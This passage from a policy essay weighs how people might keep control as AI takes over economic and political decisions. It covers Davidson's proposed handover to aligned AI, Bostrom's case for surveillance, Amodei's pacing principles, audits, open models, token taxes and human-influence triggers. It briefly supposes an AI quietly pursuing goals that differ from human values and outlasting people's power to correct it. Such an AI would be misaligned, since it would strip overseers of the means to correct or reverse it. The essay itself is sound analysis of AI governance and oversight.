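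The analogy to aristocrats has some force against the view that humans should rule simply because they are human. But a ruined aristocrat could get a job, marry an industrialist's daughter or stand for Parliament, because the new society still had uses for him. Disempowered people might not have such options. Barnett's argument also depends on the change remaining peaceful after AI systems no longer need anything from people.

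It is also uncertain whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. If they feel nothing, a future run by them could be Toner's Disneyland with no children. If they can flourish, a world full of them would be valuable even if people had little say in it, and keeping them under permanent human control might be wrong. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not.

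Davidson thinks people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could govern better by people's own standards. If so, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, even if AI has no interests of its own. He compares some human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. People already hand over decisions to surgeons and pilots for similar reasons, and passengers don't usually feel disempowered by being unable to fly the plane.

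But passengers can choose another airline next time. Sienicki and Sienicki think meaningful agency doesn't require people to supervise everything AI does, as long as they can challenge its decisions and change the arrangement. Davidson's handover could meet this condition if people were able to reverse it. Well-aligned AI would presumably help if they asked.

The danger is that people might be wrong about how well aligned the AI was. If they found out after 30 years that it had been pursuing something slightly different from what they valued, they would need the power to correct it. They would also need that power if their values changed. Suppose that in 1800 a country had permanently handed its government to a perfectly obedient machine that enforced the moral views of the time. Its people might have become very rich, but they could not have abolished slavery or given women the vote unless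 the machine allowed it.

Losing this power would be a harm even if nobody was poor. It would also remove what makes an economy dynamic in the thick sense. A permanently disempowered society couldn't reject its government or its economy the way shoppers could reject ScotTowels Junior by not buying it.

Keeping the power to correct mistakes has downsides. If well-aligned AI could cure diseases faster without human oversight, some people would die because oversight delayed the cures. How much delay is worthwhile depends on how confident people are that the AI is aligned and on whether they could take control back. Davidson himself wants strong evidence of deep alignment before a full handover. Even with such evidence, a reversible handover seems better than a permanent one, unless keeping it reversible would lead to a great many deaths.

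## Proposals for keeping economic experiments open to people

A handover to AI is easier to reverse if only a few organisations build the most advanced systems, because a government can then find and stop those organisations. AI safety researchers have often favoured such arrangements. Toner lists three: having very few leading AI projects, perhaps only one; requiring a licence to train the most capable models; and limiting who can obtain dangerous ones. She agrees that a catastrophe would end dynamism, but thinks that preventing it by massively concentrating power would also be a failure.

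### The case for central control

The best-known argument for central control is Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. Humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If only one person in a million wanted to do this, that would still be about 8,000 people today.

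Police usually catch murderers after the murder, but with such an invention that would be too late. Bostrom therefore argues that a civilisation able to survive any invention of this kind would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", possibly before the invention exists. It is unclear how far he is recommending this.

Toner calls this probably her least favourite paper on existential risk. She has three answers to people who ask what else could deal with black balls. She thinks humanity is probably doomed anyway if they exist. Many researchers also focus on solutions to black balls without seeming to care how bad those solutions would be in a world without black balls. And many dangerous technologies are probably dark grey, so the harm they do depends on how society handles them.

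Some made-up numbers illustrate the second answer. Suppose surveillance would prevent 80% of black-ball disasters but have a 20% chance of producing a permanent tyranny, and the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of a black ball is 10%, surveillance cuts that risk to 2% but adds a 20% risk of tyranny. Surveillance is worth having only if the chance of a black ball is above 25%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but anyone who counts only the black-ball disasters will always prefer more control.

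One reply to Toner is that dynamism needs some stability. De Soto's button-makers could plan to split their proceeds for years because they expected people to go on buying buttons. If AI caused the products worth making to change every few months, an enforceable contract would be of little use to them. People also learn to cooperate by dealing with one another repeatedly under the same rules. Freedom for AI developers can therefore make it harder for everyone else to run experiments. On this view, societies should build houses and power stations much more freely, but decide together whether to build AI that is smarter than people, rather than leave the choice to whoever is least cautious.

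This is a good argument for slower change, but not for concentrated power, because a single AI project could move very fast and ten competing projects could all obey the same speed limit.

### Slowing the leading companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for US legislation:

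1. Companies assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they sell.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
5. The government can block training or release if a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

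The waiting period is the proposal most relevant to gradual disempowerment. If each model helps to build the next, the people supervising the work have less and less time to understand it, and a waiting period gives them some of that time back. But it doesn't affect models that companies already use. The insurer could keep cutting adjusters throughout the 90 days, because it doesn't need a better model to do so.

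Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Others want to go further. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which companies could exceed only after proving their safeguards work.

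David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models can't. A $5 million audit would ruin a company with sales of $2 million but barely affect one with sales of $50 billion. A size threshold would solve most of this problem. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory testing only for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which would exempt the cook's kitchen software. The threshold would not exempt a newcomer trying to compete with Anthropic, and safety advocates worry about some of the smaller models too.

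The companies also have an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Competitors who agree to hold back a product look much like a cartel. Nine days after the first essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit claiming that coordination among the four companies could harm paying subscribers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A law would avoid much of this difficulty because each company would be obeying a public rule instead of a private agreement with its rivals.

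Anthropic has begun to restrain itself without a law. It plans to try a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to require, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though smaller research projects are continuing and will recover some of the lost time. This restraint is real, but its small size suggests how much a company thinks it can do alone.

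### Transparency and outside audits

Toner prefers measures that fit Postrel's five rules. Transparency lets people act on better information and criticise what they find, while outside auditors make a company's promises easier to believe. Neither requires a central authority to choose which products should exist. Both mainly help people make informed decisions, since a town can't object to an AI system if it doesn't know how the system behaves.

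The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a test of the voluntary version. Six companies signed the one-page document on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies meet these deadlines, but the accord has no enforcement mechanism, so a company that misses a deadline faces mainly embarrassment.

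Even compulsory audits can be weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports risk reports but doesn't see how to specify one that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic already wrote a safety document to satisfy a Californian law, separate from the policy it actually follows. He also thinks the companies haven't given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

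Auditors can also be the problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would create a public state registry where AI auditors enrol and let people report misconduct by those auditors. That could expose an auditor who approves everything, but it wouldn't change who pays the auditor.

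Governments can be secretive too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the Trump administration was keeping its rulebook for frontier models private, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. A founder who isn't invited to meetings at the White House has to guess what the rules require, while a large company that attends may learn this there.

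Like tests for deception, these audits examine models, so they wouldn't show whether the insurer's four adjusters could still do the job.

### Open models and defensive technology

Open-weight models mainly protect people's ability to enter a market, though they also limit what the big AI suppliers can charge. The cook could keep using a model she had downloaded even if its developer disliked her business or wanted to copy it. She could also adapt the model to kitchens in ways the developer had never considered.

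But nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. Toner would accept delaying the release of the most capable open models somewhat, as a narrow exception. A country without large data centres may also have to rely on foreign ones to run these models.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in 2023 to make openness safer by developing defences faster than weapons. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic and "acc" for acceleration. His examples include cleaner indoor air, more secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. If a virus can't spread easily in offices and trains, there is less need to watch everyone who could make one. D/acc is an alternative to the surveillance Bostrom describes, at least for dark-grey balls.

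A defensive approach works only where a good defence is possible, and somebody has to pay for it. A restaurant that installs air filters also protects the people its customers meet later from infection, but those people pay the restaurant nothing, so private firms will tend to buy too few filters. Governments could subsidise the filters.

Defence may not stay decentralised either. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and the US government sees no immediate widespread threat. Defenders benefit from learning of such a weakness before criminals do, but they learned of this one from a company whose unreleased models they can't use themselves.

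Buterin has also described an emergency brake for cases where defence isn't enough. Large AI chips would run only with fresh weekly signatures from three international bodies, and withholding those signatures could cut the world's AI computing by 90% or more for a year or two. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't switch off one company and spare another. This is still central control, and the bodies could demand something from everyone in return for signing.

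### Taxing AI use and sharing its ownership

None of these measures gives an income to people whose work nobody needs. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including Daron Acemoglu, signed the statement *We Must Act Now*, but it names no specific measures, as The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* notes. Amodei does suggest some in his June essay, including wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. If the demand for labour falls permanently, he would consider a universal basic income, or universal capital accounts that give everyone some investments.

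Governments would need new revenue for this, because they now rely heavily on taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of national income:

s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of national income when the labour share is 60%, but less than 10% when the labour share is 10%.

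Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and produce. If a provider charges a customer $1 and the tax rate is 10%, it pays the government 10 cents. The customer's country gets the money, so Greece could tax AI that Greeks use even if the model runs in Texas. Cloud companies, which own the computers, would check the count in up to three stages:

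1. They compare the AI company's reported tokens with their own records.
2. If that fails, they charge a standard amount for the type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil.
3. As a last resort, auditors inspect how the model produced its output.

Irwin and colleagues rate the tax as highly auditable, but they say nobody has solved the first two stages, so for now every audit would have to use the third. Companies that run open models on their own machines would avoid the system. To catch them, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into registers of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. These measures would reduce the independence that makes open models valuable.

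The tax also applies only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so the insurer would pay nothing on the software that replaced its adjusters. The tax is a reasonable way to raise money, but it would do little to slow automation, unlike Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax on each automated task.

Irwin and colleagues share Drago and Laine's worry about governments that depend on AI revenue, and want a token tax in place before that happens. But a token tax would also raise its revenue from AI. It might do slightly better than a tax on data centres, because it brings in money only while people can afford to buy things. If people got their spending money from the government, though, the government would have little financial reason to keep providing it.

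Shared ownership gives people a claim that is harder to cancel than a government benefit. Suppose a government puts $5,000 of shares in an account for every newborn. At 7% growth a year, the account holds about $38,000 after 30 years, and the holder can spend 4% of it, or about $1,500, a year. At 15% growth, it holds about $331,000 and provides about $13,000 a year. The accounts pay most when capital grows very quickly, which is also when wages are likely to matter least. They would not help a bookkeeper who loses her job next year, and small shareholders would have as little control over companies as they do now.

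In a Mint column, the economist Kaushik Basu argues for a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, to be distributed to people below a certain income. He is mainly concerned about power, because he thinks the threat of a few very wealthy people using AI to end democracy is more realistic than that of AI turning on its creators. A wealth tax could limit that threat, provided governments introduce it while they are still stronger than the people they want to tax.

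### Competition rules and guaranteed access to models

Even with an income, the cook can't start a business if the only good AI supplier refuses to serve her. Competition law could require the largest suppliers to offer everyone the same published terms, give long notice before ending a service and let customers move their data. Regulators could also stop AI developers from buying promising customers such as Cursor. Similar rules could require platforms to admit AI agents that work for shoppers.

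An American precedent suggests that access to a dominant company's technology helps others invent, within limits. In 1956, an antitrust settlement forced AT&T's Bell System to license its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and other economists later found that inventions building on those patents increased by 17% in the first five years, mostly because of young and small companies. But they did not increase in telecommunications equipment, where Bell still controlled the market. Guaranteed access to AI models might similarly produce many new kitchen programs and travel companies, but few new rivals to OpenAI. To encourage such rivals, regulators might have to separate the companies that supply AI from those that compete with its users.

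A right to buy access to AI models means little without a limit on the price, but if regulators set the limit too low, suppliers have less reason to build better models. Suppliers also need to be able to refuse dangerous customers, and a supplier could use safety as an excuse to refuse a competitor. An independent body could hear appeals, though a small business that was refused might run out of money before the body decided.

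### Decisions that only people may make

A law can reserve some decisions for people. Autonomous weapons are one of the clearest cases. Amodei's June essay proposes making them subject to courts, legislation and senior human officials, because a fully automated drone army could carry out an unlawful order that trained soldiers might refuse. Other candidates include criminal verdicts, constitutional changes and decisions to give AI systems more authority. People might also keep some ordinary jobs to preserve the skills involved.

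The European Union already has a weak version of this in its data protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. A company could try to avoid the rule by employing someone to approve whatever the software recommends, but European regulators have said that such token involvement doesn't count. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court also held that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This makes the rule harder to evade, but someone still has to find out how much the lender relied on the score.

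A useful rule would therefore have to require more than a signature. It could require that reviewers have enough time for each case, can refuse to sign without being penalised, and regularly practise without the software. Each of these requirements costs money, and the adjusters' 42-minute reviews would make insurance more expensive.

Reserving decisions for people can also block human experiments. If only a licensed person could approve a menu, the cook would face the same kind of obstacle as Vidal Sassoon did with his pincurling test. The rule does the least damage where mistakes are hard to reverse and new methods bring little benefit, as with a declaration of war, and the most in fields where people are still discovering what AI can do well.

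### Measures that trigger action

A government could leave decisions open to AI and act only if people's influence fell too far, rather than make a permanent choice. Regulators could build on the warning signs that RAND's researchers propose. They could, for example, require insurers to plant 50 false claims a year among the real ones, and to hire and retrain adjusters whenever people caught fewer than half.

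For one company, such a test is cheap and fairly reliable. If the adjusters can catch 70% of mistakes, chance alone would trigger the rule in about one test in a thousand. If the share they can catch has fallen to 30%, the test would detect the decline more than 99% of the time. But the insurer could train its staff to recognise planted claims, so the regulator should write the claims and change them often.

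Influence over a whole economy is much harder to measure. Governments could track the labour share, household spending as a share of all sales, and how many young firms could survive losing their main AI supplier. None of these measures influence directly, and people could argue for years about where to set the threshold. The Decoder quotes Tom Cunningham of METR describing economists as "driving in fog" about the effects of AI. This uncertainty is a reason to start collecting the figures now and to begin with mild consequences, such as a public inquiry.

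The trigger also has to take effect while people still have enough power to act on it. A rule that applied only once the labour share fell below 5% might come into force after strikes and wage taxes had stopped mattering. Amodei's fifth principle is a similar trigger, but it depends on what models can do, so a model could stay below every limit while people lost influence to it.

### Who has to agree

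These measures protect different things, and some of them restrict the experiments they are meant to keep open.

| Proposal | Mainly protects | Cost to dynamism |
|---|---|---|
| Slower frontier development | Decisions and skill, by giving people time | High if the rules keep out new developers |
| Transparency and audits | Decisions | Low if small firms are exempt |
| Open models | Entry | Low, unless misuse leads to harsh controls |
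| Defensive technology | Entry and decisions | Low |
| Taxes on AI use | Income | Moderate, because trying AI costs more |
| Shared ownership | Income and ownership | Low |
| Competition and access rules | Entry | Low to moderate, depending on the price |
| Reserved human decisions | Decisions and skill | High where methods change quickly |
| Triggers based on human influence | Decisions and skill | Depends on the action |

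Companies and countries can adopt some of these proposals without anyone else's agreement. A company can test its employees' skills, publish what it finds or release an open model. A country can give its citizens capital accounts, pay for air filters and enforce its own competition law. These measures cost money, but a country that adopts them doesn't have to fall behind, and it might gain if more of its people start businesses.

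The others are vulnerable to the competition that the careful insurer faced. Basu calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off. Amodei thinks even one company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. A national law can restrain foreign companies if it applies where people use a service instead of where the supplier is. France could require human review of every home insurance claim in the country, and foreign insurers would have to comply to sell there, as foreign carmakers already comply with safety standards. Token taxes use the same principle. However, the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, so Irwin and colleagues think a coalition such as the EU would have a better chance.

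Requiring human review doesn't work for exports. If French firms had to use slow human review to design machines for sale in Brazil, a foreign firm without the rule could undercut them there. It doesn't work for weapons or AI research either, because a country can't avoid the effects of faster foreign laboratories by refusing to buy their products. A government that keeps people in charge of every military decision may lose to one that lets AI make some of them.

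A country that leads in AI can slow its own companies somewhat even if its rivals don't slow theirs. Suppose each generation of AI takes six months to develop, and the leading country's companies add a 75-day wait to each one while a foreign rival's don't. If the wait delayed all their work, a one-year lead would last nearly five generations. In practice it would last longer, because the companies could do other work during the wait. Amodei wants stricter controls on chip exports to China partly to preserve such a lead. But those controls may also make China less willing to agree to a common limit, which both countries would need once the lead had gone.

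Basu goes further and doubts that being first is safe. The only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while nobody else had them, and restraint came after the Soviet Union built its own. This is a useful objection to putting all AI development in a single project, though it rests on one case, and nuclear restraint has nearly failed more than once. Unlike a bomb, an AI system can also have peaceful everyday uses, so a government that held back would give up income as well as military power.
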